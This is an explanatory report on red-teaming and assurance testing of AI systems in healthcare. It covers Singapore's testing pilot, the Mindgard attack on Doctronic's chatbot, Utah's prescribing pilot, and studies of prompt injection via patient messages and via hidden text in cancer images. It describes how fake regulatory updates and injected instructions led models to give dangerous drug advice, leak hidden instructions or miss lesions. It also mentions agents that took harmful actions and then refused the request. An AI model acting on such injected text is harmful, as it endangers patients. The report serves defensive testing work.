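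These decisions took so long that little time remained for testing. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, though PRISM Eval and Verify AI ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and a few spent several hundred hours.

### Access levels

A tester with more access can explain more of what went wrong and take less on trust.

| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains uncertain |
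|---|---|---|
| Public interface only | An outsider can cause a particular failure | Which component failed, and whether the system's records show other failures |
| System documents and logs | Where in the system the failure arose, and how the deployer meant the system to work | Whether the documents and logs are complete and accurate |
| Internal code, records and staff interviews | Whether the controls work as described and staff follow them | Anything outside the auditor's sample, or that staff concealed |

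Changi General Hospital's test shows the value of checking intermediate results as well as the final output. The hospital's application reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight facts, such as the number of polyps, and recommends when the patient should return. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains that SoftServe compared both the facts and the recommendations with answers from medical experts. The recommendation was sometimes right when a fact was wrong, apparently because different findings can lead to the same advice. A tester who saw only the recommendation would have missed these errors, which might have changed the advice for another patient.

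Access also helps testers who play the role of attackers. CheckMate's application works in several steps. The testing firm Advai refined its attacks after learning what each step passed to the next. A real attacker might not have known this, so a report should state how much the testers could see. In four of the pilot's 17 cases, testers had trouble because the application didn't record its intermediate steps in enough detail.

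In five cases, confidentiality limited access to test data, the applications' standing instructions and sometimes the applications themselves. The hospital dealt with this by removing patients' identities from the reports before testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also propose using AI to summarise or analyse material that the company can't show to auditors directly. The auditors would then have to trust the AI's summary, which may contain mistakes.

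Some testing firms in the pilot, too, didn't want to publish much about their attack methods, which clients pay them for. This makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test or judge how thorough it was.

### Precautions around live services

The safest way to attack a hospital's system is in a staging environment, a copy that runs the same software isolated from real users. SoftServe tested the Changi application in a secure staging environment with about 100 anonymised reports. Most testers in the pilot used their own testing platforms, which were hard to install inside a deployer's network at short notice. They could still test from outside the network if the application had an external software interface or the deployer could share suitably anonymised data.

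AI agents need more elaborate copies, because they act through other software. Microsoft recommends using stand-ins for outside tools to check that an agent passes on the right data, and simulating tool failures to check its reliability. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 50 simulated services, including email, payments and customer records. Testers can attack an agent there without sending real money or messages, then reset everything to the same starting point and try again. A similar environment for a haulier could let an agent redirect a simulated load.

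A copy may differ from the original, for example in its permissions, so some checks have to take place on the live service, with precautions. At the imaginary hospital, these might include:

- Test accounts for a dummy patient and a dummy nurse, with no access to real records.
- Synthetic patient data, meaning invented records that resemble real ones. These protect privacy but may lack the odd abbreviations and contradictions of real notes.
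- A block on outgoing messages, so that no real patient receives a reply meant for the test.
- Stop conditions, which are events that end the test at once. The testers might stop if a real patient's details appeared in an answer, or if the chatbot became too slow for staff to use.

Good test data is hard to obtain even without these restrictions, and this was a major difficulty in 13 of the pilot's 17 cases. Changi General Hospital had historical records, but experts had to add the correct answers before SoftServe could use the records for automated testing. The team could not generate suitable synthetic reports with an algorithm in the time available.

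### Experts, automated tools and AI agents

Human experts are best at deciding which failures would be dangerous. A doctor knows that a wrong polyp count can matter more than a clumsy sentence, and a dispatcher knows which delivery instructions would look suspicious. But their time is scarce, and nobody can try thousands of attacks by hand.

Testers use automated tools to produce large numbers of tests. At Changi Airport, experts chose the scenarios and software generated many variations on them. PRISM Eval used an automated tool to make thousands of attempts to draw unsafe answers from the chatbot. Guardrails AI worked with the airport's staff to invent types of visitor, then used a language model to write many unusual questions for those visitors to ask.

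Several toolkits for automated red-teaming are freely available, including Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers say that such tools require testers to write code, choose among dozens of attacks and interpret the output. Their company, Dreadnode, has built an AI agent that handles these tasks after a tester describes the goal in ordinary language. They report that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours, and that in a case study about 85% of its attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model succeeded without any code written by people. Dreadnode has a commercial interest in these results, and the case study tested a model alone, not a deployed system.

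Building a good automated test can take a lot of human work. Chen and colleagues used an AI agent to develop attacks, but their project still took over 16,000 hours of work by 17 red-teaming specialists and $120,000 in AI model fees. People reviewed the attacks and designed a separate check for each of the 3,876 red-teaming tasks. A hospital could reuse this sort of work much more cheaply, but someone would still have to adapt it to the hospital's own software and risks.

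A government trial in Singapore also used AI agents to test chatbots. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox*, a law firm's summary, reports that the agents ran large-scale safety tests in various languages and formats with much less manual effort, but made some errors.

### AI agents as clinical security auditors

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) tested whether agents could carry out a written audit without help. Each agent received a clinical prediction model, a patient dataset and instructions for the audit. It had to write its own code for four tests, combine the results into a score out of 100 and save a report, all within 40 steps.

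Three of the tests were attacks. Two of these altered patient data to measure how easily the model's predictions changed. The third, membership inference, was an attempt to determine whether a particular patient's record had been in the training data. The fourth test checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 70% of patients given a 70% risk of death actually died.

Three AI agents each audited the same six models three times, for 54 runs in total. Three of the models diagnosed breast cancer, and the other three predicted deaths in intensive care.

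| Agent's underlying model | Successful audits | Approximate cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

GPT-4o failed in seven runs, or 39%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is wide, from 20% to 61%. In five of the failures the agent stopped without saving a report, and in a sixth it saved an empty file. In the seventh it got all four test results about right but combined them incorrectly, giving a model 34.84 points instead of 56.84. Eniolade had no step-by-step logs and could only infer the causes.

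The wrong total is the most worrying of these failures because a plausible number is harder to notice than a missing report. The error was harmless in this case, since any score below 65 meant "not recommended" and the correct total would have led to the same verdict. The study used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, an old model, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how often current agents fail.

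The agents' successes show only that they could follow an audit plan, not that they could write one or discover a new attack, because the instructions outlined how to carry out each attack. The agents audited fairly simple statistical models, not deployed systems. The scoring method comes from Eniolade's own earlier preprint, and no outside group has validated it. Eniolade contrasts the 25 minutes Claude needed for all six models with the weeks a manual audit would take, but the study didn't include human auditors.

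The marking was also lenient, since an agent could earn full marks with a total up to five points from the reference answer. One intensive-care model had a reference score of 77.71, which meant "conditional" approval, while "production" approval required 80. An agent could have given the model 82, recommended it for production and still passed. In practice, the average scores from Claude and GPT-4.1 were all within one point of the reference.

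A correctly calculated score may not show whether a model is secure. Two of the six models got perfect scores for resisting one of the attacks. Eniolade acknowledges that these models may have been robust or that the attack may have been poorly suited to that type of model, and the audit could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Repeated trials

A language model's answers to the same input vary, so testers have to repeat each test and report how often the system failed. In the Standard Chartered test, PwC compared draft emails that the application had written from identical inputs to see how much they varied.

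Even specialists can underestimate how many attempts it takes to catch a rare failure. By section 1's formula, catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 independent attempts. In a guest article for the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts would be enough, but that many independent attempts would miss such a failure about 37% of the time (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37).

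Testers should report the results for each input separately. If a hospital is told only that there were "4 leaks in 50 attempts", it can't tell whether one input caused all the leaks or several did.

### Errors in grading

A person or a program has to decide whether each answer was a failure. In the Singapore pilot, human reviewers and AI graders each took part in 13 or 14 cases (the report's text and table differ by one). Nine or ten cases used fixed rules, such as a script that checks whether a date is correct.

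AI graders can read thousands of answers and judge tone and meaning in ways a simple script can't, but their results depend heavily on how their instructions define a failure. A standard measure of a summary's quality may give every fact equal weight, so a colonoscopy summary that gets nine facts right but leaves out the number of polyps could score 90% and be useless to the doctor. The word "faithful" is also ambiguous. One grader may require the source to support every statement, while another may require only that the source doesn't contradict it. An invented allergy would fail the stricter check but could pass the other.

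An AI grader may also share the blind spots of the system it grades if both use the same model or closely related ones. Leigh Bates of PwC warned of this in the pilot's report, though he said his firm had not seen it in its own assessments.

Small grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot leaks a record in 10 of 1,000 conversations, and a grader catches 90% of the leaks but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless conversations. It would report 9 real leaks and about 20 false ones, which makes the leak rate look almost three times as high as it is. People can remove the false alarms by checking all 29 flagged conversations, but they won't find the leak that the grader missed, so they also need to check a sample of the conversations it passed.

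When an agent can take actions, testers should check what it did as well as what it wrote. Chen and colleagues found that some agents often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request. Someone who graded only the written reply could mark this behaviour as safe. Their own graders inspected the simulated service afterwards to check, for example, whether an unauthorised payment had gone through. Testers at a freight company could similarly check whether the delivery address had changed.

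Human judgement and fixed rules can fail too. Experts get tired and may be too busy to review many answers. SoftServe turned the medical guidelines behind the colonoscopy recommendations into a computer program, then found that it didn't cover some unusual cases. When a question has a correct answer, a script is still cheap and easy to inspect. AI Verify Foundation expects some testers to replace AI graders with rules or smaller models as they move beyond the pilot.

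### Severity, repair and retest

A hospital that receives a list of failures needs to know which ones to fix first. Dreadnode's system rates severity automatically and links each finding to published frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a list of the top ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit. The links help security teams compare and sort findings, but they don't show how a failure would affect a hospital's patients. For example, a leaked appointment time and a leaked HIV diagnosis might belong to the same category, but the harm would be very different.

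Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. In the imaginary hospital example, a wrong version number could be corrected, but an embarrassing leak rate would have to stay. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might see a summary or a redacted version. A redacted version of the hospital report could give the leak rate without explaining how to cause the leak.

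After a repair, testers need to run the same attack again, often enough to tell an improvement from luck. Suppose the hospital's chatbot leaked in 4 of 50 attempts before the repair and in 1 of 50 afterwards. If the true rate had stayed at 8%, one leak or none would still occur about one time in 12. The repair probably helped, but the hospital would need more attempts to be confident. It should also rerun some of the tests that the chatbot passed earlier, in case the repair broke something else.

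Retesting also takes experts' time. At Changi General Hospital, the team struggled to get enough expert labels to test each small improvement. It concluded that 100 documents could not represent the variety of real reports, and suggested that measuring real-world accuracy might require 1,000.

### After the pilot

In July 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Testing an application can take up to three months and leads to a case study or report. The foundation says that taking part does not give an application regulatory approval.

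The programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This total matches the pilot's 17 plus 13 new ones. Changi General Hospital took part again, this time with Guardrails AI, to test a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses. A medical school tested a voice program that trains students to talk to patients. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) has a one-page summary of each case from both rounds.

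In one of the new cases, Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots, worked with the testing firm Dynamo AI on risks that included religious, racial and royal sensitivities. According to AI Verify Foundation, they concluded that deployers can't simply copy guardrails (the filters that block unwanted inputs and answers) from one setting to another. The same probably applies to hospitals, where a filter that blocks discussion of drug overdoses could hinder emergency staff.

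Singapore has also begun to assess the firms that test AI systems. Under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a firm must demonstrate its technical competence for specific testing services, its finances and its capacity. Accreditation lasts 12 months and does not guarantee that the systems the firm tests are safe. The foundation has since announced the first accredited firms.

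Participants in the pilot had also asked for common standards, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI systems. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind.

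## What have security tests of medical AI found?

In January 2026, Utah launched the first US programme in which an AI system may legally take part in routine prescription renewals. The system comes from Doctronic, a New York startup that also offers the public a free chatbot for health questions. That same month, the security firm Mindgard attacked the public chatbot and got it to give dangerous medical advice. Doctronic and the state replied that the refill service is a different system with stronger safeguards. Mindgard's test showed that the chatbot had a weakness, but not whether anyone could use it to obtain a drug.

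### The attack on the public chatbot

Mindgard is a London company that grew out of Lancaster University and sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* was the first to report its results. By feeding the chatbot fake regulatory updates, the researchers got it to:

- claim that COVID-19 vaccines were under suspension;
- give the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual level for most adults;
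- class methamphetamine as an unrestricted medicine and recommend it as a treatment.

The chatbot also disclosed parts of its hidden standing instructions, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, attributed this to the same weakness that makes prompt injection possible. Doctronic's two chief executives, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, agreed that this weakness is a general property of such models but disagreed with him about the consequences.

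Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Axios that the targets were among the easiest he had ever broken. Mindgard sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but Pavelle accepted that the chatbot had produced unsafe text. He objected that the effect lasted for a single session and changed nothing for other users.

Someone who feeds a chatbot false announcements mostly deceives himself. The chatbot's false advice can hurt other people only if it leaves the conversation. According to Axios, one way this could happen is that a manipulated session could distort a medical summary or a refill recommendation. A doctor who relied on that summary would be reading false information from the attacker.

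### Two notices, two closed tickets

Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January. According to Mindgard's post about the test, someone replied personally that day and passed the report to an internal team. On 25 January, Mindgard received an automated message saying that the issue was resolved. On 27 January, it told the company that the flaws were still there and that it planned to go public. Doctronic closed the ticket again on 29 January.

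When Axios published the story, the researchers said the flaws remained. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic takes security research seriously, welcomes responsible disclosure (a private warning before publication) and runs its own adversarial tests. Those statements may well be true, but the company's handling of the report suggests that its support desk had no good way to handle a security warning. Closing a ticket doesn't show that a flaw has been fixed. Only repeating the attack could have shown whether the chatbot still failed, and by Mindgard's account it did. Outsiders who test a product uninvited also take a legal risk (see section 8).

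### Doctronic's defence

In response to the findings, Pavelle said that a licensed physician reviews every prescription nationwide before it is authorised. He also said that Doctronic excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin from all its programmes, whatever a conversation or generated note contains.

Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah service has further protections. It takes the patient's medications from existing records, renews only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. Cases with unusual behaviour go to a physician. A second AI layer, which the company calls its "guardian", monitors conversations for risky behaviour and medical emergencies. He said it was "absolutely impossible" for the chatbot to change the code that limits prescriptions.

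Much of this matches the state's contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs on a fixed list. Patients must verify their identity and photograph the label or bottle of their current medicine. The software then checks the prescription with Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If ordinary code outside the language model enforces these rules, someone could trick the model into offering a triple dose of OxyContin, but the model could not order it.

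But a contract describes what a system should do. An auditor would need to inspect the code or attack a copy of the service to check that the system does it, and Mindgard did neither. When asked about the claim that Utah uses a different system, Garraghan said his firm could not prove or disprove that another version of the chatbot existed.

| | Public chatbot | Utah refill service |
|---|---|---|
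| Did Mindgard test it? | Yes, in January 2026 | No |
| Did an attack produce dangerous advice? | Yes | Unknown |
| What stands between bad advice and a drug? | Physician review, according to Doctronic | Physician review in the first phase, a fixed drug list and checks against records |
| Did the test show harm to a patient? | No | No |

The chatbot's failures still matter even though it is separate from the prescription-renewal system. In its proposal to the state, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic says its service helps tens of thousands of people a day. The agreement covers only prescription renewals on Doctronic's website, so the pilot's reporting rules and physician review don't protect people who ask the public chatbot for advice. Most of them will ask honest questions and never see the failures that Mindgard provoked, but some may still act on an answer without consulting a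 doctor, which a drug list can't prevent.

Pavelle was less certain about drugs on the list. He conceded that "you never know" whether people might try to get improper doses of them, but doubted there was much of a black market for statins, the common cholesterol drugs. The list goes well beyond statins, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another cause of internal bleeding.

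A patient could get an unsafe prescription renewal without any technical attack, just by not mentioning an ulcer. Patients can mislead human doctors in the same way, so a fair test would give the same false history to both the software and doctors. This would also show whether the software is easier to fool, which an attack on the software alone can't do.

### Physician review and its planned reduction

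Doctronic's strongest defence is that a physician checks the AI's work, but the pilot is designed to reduce that check. The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus cases the AI passes to a doctor |

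In the third phase, a random sample of 10% would miss any single bad renewal 90% of the time. If an attacker obtained ten bad renewals, the chance of catching at least one would be about 65% (1 − 0.9^10), or about 40% with a 5% sample. The patient might already have taken the drug by the time a bad renewal was caught. The company also plans for AI to review every conversation, but a reviewing model may accept the same false information as the model it is checking.

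The plan for phase two has become less clear. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in that phase. For 1,000 renewals, that would mean 100 reviews instead of the 1,000 the agreement requires. The difference would be large enough to change what an auditor could conclude about the safeguard.

Even if doctors review every renewal, they could miss the effects of a manipulated conversation. The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic and judge each case from the information the AI has gathered. If that information left out a side effect or included a made-up normal blood test result, a careful doctor could reasonably approve the renewal. A doctor with independent access to the patient's record would be more likely to notice the problem.

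A more useful security test would attack a copy of the refill service. The agreement already requires Doctronic to keep its testing environments separate from the live system, so testers could set up a dummy patient and prescription in one of them. They could check whether the order sent to the pharmacy ever differed from the original prescription, whether the AI approved a case it should have passed to a doctor, and whether its summary omitted or obscured anything the doctor needed to know. The state would learn far more about the pilot from a failure on any of these checks than from another unsafe sentence by the public chatbot.

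### Utah's assessment

About three months after the launch, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The update acknowledged that an outside red-team report, apparently Mindgard's, had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office concluded that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users" and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised supply of controlled substances. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

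The conclusion about typical users is reasonable, given that doctors were approving every prescription, but it is little evidence about adversaries, who are not typical users. The absence of reported incidents is also weak evidence this early. Even if all 250 patients in phase one went without a serious incident, the rule of three from section 2 would still allow a serious-incident rate of up to about 1.2%. That bound would apply to the AI and the reviewing doctor together, and the AI alone could do worse.

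By then, the office had received only two monthly reports from the company. Doctronic had also supplied the analysis of cases where its doctors and its AI disagreed, which rated the risks from none to "minor-to-moderate". The office told MedCity News that it had known about this type of risk before the pilot began and had built in several layers of protection for that reason. It called independent red-teaming valuable.

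Yet the safety and testing protocols in the agreement don't include red-teaming. They list measures such as how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, and how satisfied customers are. They don't specify the scores needed to move to the next phase. A separate cybersecurity clause requires reasonable protection against data leaks and regular updates to meet new threats. An attack that changes a clinical decision without leaking data could fall outside both sets of rules.

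In April, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that physicians were still reviewing every refill. It said medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and suggested many changes, some of which the state adopted. In the letter, the department invited the board to examine how often the AI and the physicians agreed, but it did not mention Mindgard's findings or propose an adversarial test.

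### Five months of agreement rates

In May, Utah released figures from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal for 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 100 requests, doctors therefore questioned about six or seven renewals and considered about nine referrals unnecessary.

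A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals. In 97% of the recommended renewals, either the first or the second doctor approved based on the information the AI had gathered. The second review could only raise this approval rate. To detect mistaken approvals, Doctronic would also have to have second doctors review a sample of the renewals the first had approved.

These figures are useful measures of ordinary performance. The AI tended to refer too many cases, which, as the state pointed out, is better in a new system than referring too few. But the patients presumably wanted the right medicine and had no reason to manipulate the software, so the figures don't measure resistance to attack. The American College of Physicians, which objects to renewals without prior physician review, warned that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe for independent use.

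Doctronic's earlier research has the same gap. In its proposal to Utah, the company cited its own scientists' study of 500 telehealth consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%, and the study found no invented clinical facts. Mindgard's findings don't contradict these results, because the study used records of real consultations, while Mindgard deliberately supplied false information. The study also tested diagnosis, while the pilot concerns refills. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

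### Where the pilot stands

After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the state had begun an independent review. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, lists outside validation of the company's data, tighter requirements for patient records and continuity of care, and the removal of one drug from the list. The Inquirer reported in July that several drugs had been removed, including one for irregular heartbeats, and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

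The doctors who supplied the figures work for Doctronic, so outside validation would address one weakness in the evidence. But if the reviewers check only the agreement rates, the refill service's resistance to attack will remain untested. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has raised a concern about "scope creep", in which vendors make large changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny it received at the start. A longer drug list would be one such change, and Pavelle hopes to add diabetes and weight-loss injections, which the company initially left out for safety.

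In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Their services range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The new pilots use outside evaluators from the beginning, which is an improvement on the Doctronic pilot, where the independent review came months after the launch.

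*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. Doctronic's original agreement was due to run for 12 months from signing in October 2025, so the pilot needed an extension or a new agreement to continue past October 2026. A renewal would be a natural time to add a security test.

### Clinicians as red-teamers

Mindgard's researchers were security specialists trying to manipulate one product. Doctors are better placed to notice an answer that sounds sensible but would be bad for a patient. In March 2025, Chang, Farah and colleagues published *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, a study in which clinicians and technical people worked in the same teams.

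The 80 participants included clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technology professionals. They wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical situations and looked for problems with safety, privacy, accuracy and bias in the answers. The researchers ran every prompt on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and GPT-4 with internet access, and later on GPT-4o, which came out after the event. Six reviewers with medical training re-examined the 1,504 responses and judged 20.1% of them inappropriate.

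The rates were 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.0% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o. All four models are now old, so these figures are out of date. Even in 2025, they did not measure how often an ordinary patient would get a bad answer, because the participants were trying to provoke bad answers. Gentler prompts would have produced lower rates from the same models.

The finding about updates remains more relevant. Later models gave inappropriate answers to 21.5% of the roughly 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately, or about 60 prompts. A hospital that looked only at the average could conclude that GPT-4 was a safe replacement and miss the questions it answered worse than GPT-3.5.

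Some of those 60 changes may have been due to chance, because the study collected only one response to each prompt from each model. Repeating every prompt 20 times would have shown which answers had really got worse, but the reviewers would have had to read about 30,000 responses, which is why few studies with human experts repeat prompts that many times.

The design is still useful because it produced prompts that others can run again. A hospital could assemble a similar team from its own doctors, nurses, pharmacists and software staff, keep the prompts they write, and repeat them after each update. It should keep some of them private, because developers may train on public prompts, deliberately or not, and a model's score can then improve more than its medical judgement. The team should also write new prompts from time to time, since a fixed set can't reveal a failure that nobody thought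 of when writing it.

Chang and colleagues mostly measured wrong or unsuitable answers from general-purpose models. They did not test a medical product with its own records, filters and staff, and no patient acted on the answers. An unsuitable answer about a drug dose might lead to an injury, or a pharmacist might quickly catch it.

### Prompt injection in medical advice

A patient can also get a dangerous answer to an honest question because someone else has tampered with the conversation. Lee, Jun and colleagues tested this in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in December 2025. They simulated conversations between patients and language models, and used a program to insert an attacker's text into the patient's messages to try to make the model recommend something unsafe.

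The main experiment covered 12 clinical scenarios, including supplements, opioids and drugs that can harm a fetus. Three small, inexpensive models each went through every scenario three times with an attack and three times without one, for 216 conversations. The attacks succeeded in 102 of the 108 conversations with an attack (94.4%), and in 75 of the 108 the effect persisted when the conversation continued. The success rate was 91.7% in the scenarios with the greatest potential for harm, which included thalidomide in pregnancy.

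The researchers then ran a much smaller test of three leading models of the time, using a single pregnancy scenario.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 5 |

The last three results show that stronger models could fail, but they are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Five successes in five independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%, at 95% confidence (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The main experiment's 108 attacks also provide less information than 108 independent attacks would, because they repeat the same 12 scenarios.

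All six models now have successors. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in the browser tests described in section 2, so these success rates probably overstate the vulnerability of the best current models. But the browser tests didn't include patients asking about drugs, so the result may not carry over to medical advice. Hospitals may also use cheaper or older models, which may be less resistant than the newest ones.

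The 94.4% figure also applies only after the attacker has altered the patient's message, which might require malicious software in the patient's browser or control of a service that handles the messages. The chance of harm depends on whether the attacker gets that far, whether the model then gives the unsafe advice, and whether the patient can and does follow it. Lee and colleagues measured only the second. A prescriber and a pharmacist might prevent a patient from obtaining thalidomide, but nobody has to approve the purchase of a supplement.

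### Hidden instructions in cancer images

An attacker can also hide instructions in an image. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues studied this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (February 2025). Vision language models take images as well as text, and hospitals might use them to describe scans or draft reports. The researchers added instructions to medical images showing cancer, then checked whether the models still reported the lesion. Some of the text was so faint or small that a person would probably miss it.

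Researchers made 594 attacks on four models, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core, and found all four susceptible. The models sometimes missed lesions in unaltered images too, so the researchers had to compare results with and without hidden text to avoid mistaking poor image reading for a successful attack. A hospital testing its own system would need the same comparison.

These were general-purpose models, tested outside a hospital's imaging system. In a real hospital, an attacker would need a way to alter an image before the model read it, and a radiologist might examine the same image independently. The risk would be greater if the radiologist saw only the AI's report, or if the AI decided which images needed urgent attention. In either case, hidden text that made the AI report a suspicious scan as normal could delay a diagnosis without visibly changing the scan.

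### When the AI can act

Chang, Lee, Clusmann and their colleagues all graded what models wrote, which isn't enough to evaluate a system that can order tests, change records or send prescriptions. Pavelle defended Doctronic by arguing that a chatbot may say it will change a prescription when it can't. An agent can also carry out a request and then refuse it, as some in section 3 did, and in a hospital the order would already be in the system by then.

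## Who checks the AI that hospitals use?

Utah's contract gave a state office some power to check on Doctronic. Most AI in American hospitals has no such supervisor. Medical device law covers some products (see section 7), but many others do not need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including some that hospitals write for their own patients. Several private organisations now offer voluntary checks of AI products, of how hospitals manage their AI, or of the companies that supply it.

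### The plan for a national network of laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of hospitals, universities and technology companies, had the most ambitious plan, which was to test the products themselves. Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues described it in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), which appeared in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. They argued that the United States had plenty of guidance on evaluating medical AI but no public, nationwide way to apply it.

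The paper also considered local, commercial and government-run laboratories, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* explains two of the objections. Small hospitals would fall behind if every hospital had to build its own laboratory, and laboratories run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems. The paper proposed starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches. By March 2024, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected about 30 laboratories that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

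CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* describes how laboratories would test health AI. A vendor or hospital would bring a model to a laboratory, which would measure its accuracy and compare its results across groups of patients. The laboratory would also simulate the model's effect on hospital routines, study whether staff could use it, and keep monitoring it after launch. CHAI would certify the laboratories under ISO 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, and the results would be public. Each laboratory would hold patient data from its own region, so a hospital could look for results from patients like its own.

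Shamim Nemati, a professor of medicine in San Diego, preferred government-regulated clinical trials at several sites. Anderson replied that testing models on past records would be cheaper, as Reader (2024) reported for Politico. Both had a point, because past records can show whether a model would have predicted a patient's sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but not whether a nurse would have acted on the warning.

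### Who would pay, and who would run the laboratories?

In October 2024, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas and were still discussing who the customers would be. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* records the options:

- If developers paid, they might expect a stamp of approval in return, and would probably add the cost to their prices.
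- If hospitals paid, the rich ones would get better testing.
- If they split the bill, the developer's share could grow over time.

Massachusetts awarded $550,000 of public money towards a laboratory at UMass Chan Medical School, according to Healthcare Innovation's *UMass Chan Medical School to Establish AI Assurance Lab* (2024).

Specialisation was another problem. One participant said medical AI products differ as much as a microwave, a boat and an airplane. A laboratory that specialised in one kind of imaging software might not find enough customers to survive, while one that tested every kind of product might not test any of them in depth.

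Start-ups objected most strongly to the institutions likely to host the laboratories. John Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board and ran Mayo Clinic Platform, expected major universities to run them. Julie Yoo, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, pointed out that several candidates had their own AI incubators, whose products could compete with those the candidates would review. Vendors and hospitals at the Las Vegas meeting also feared for their intellectual property if a competitor housed the laboratory.

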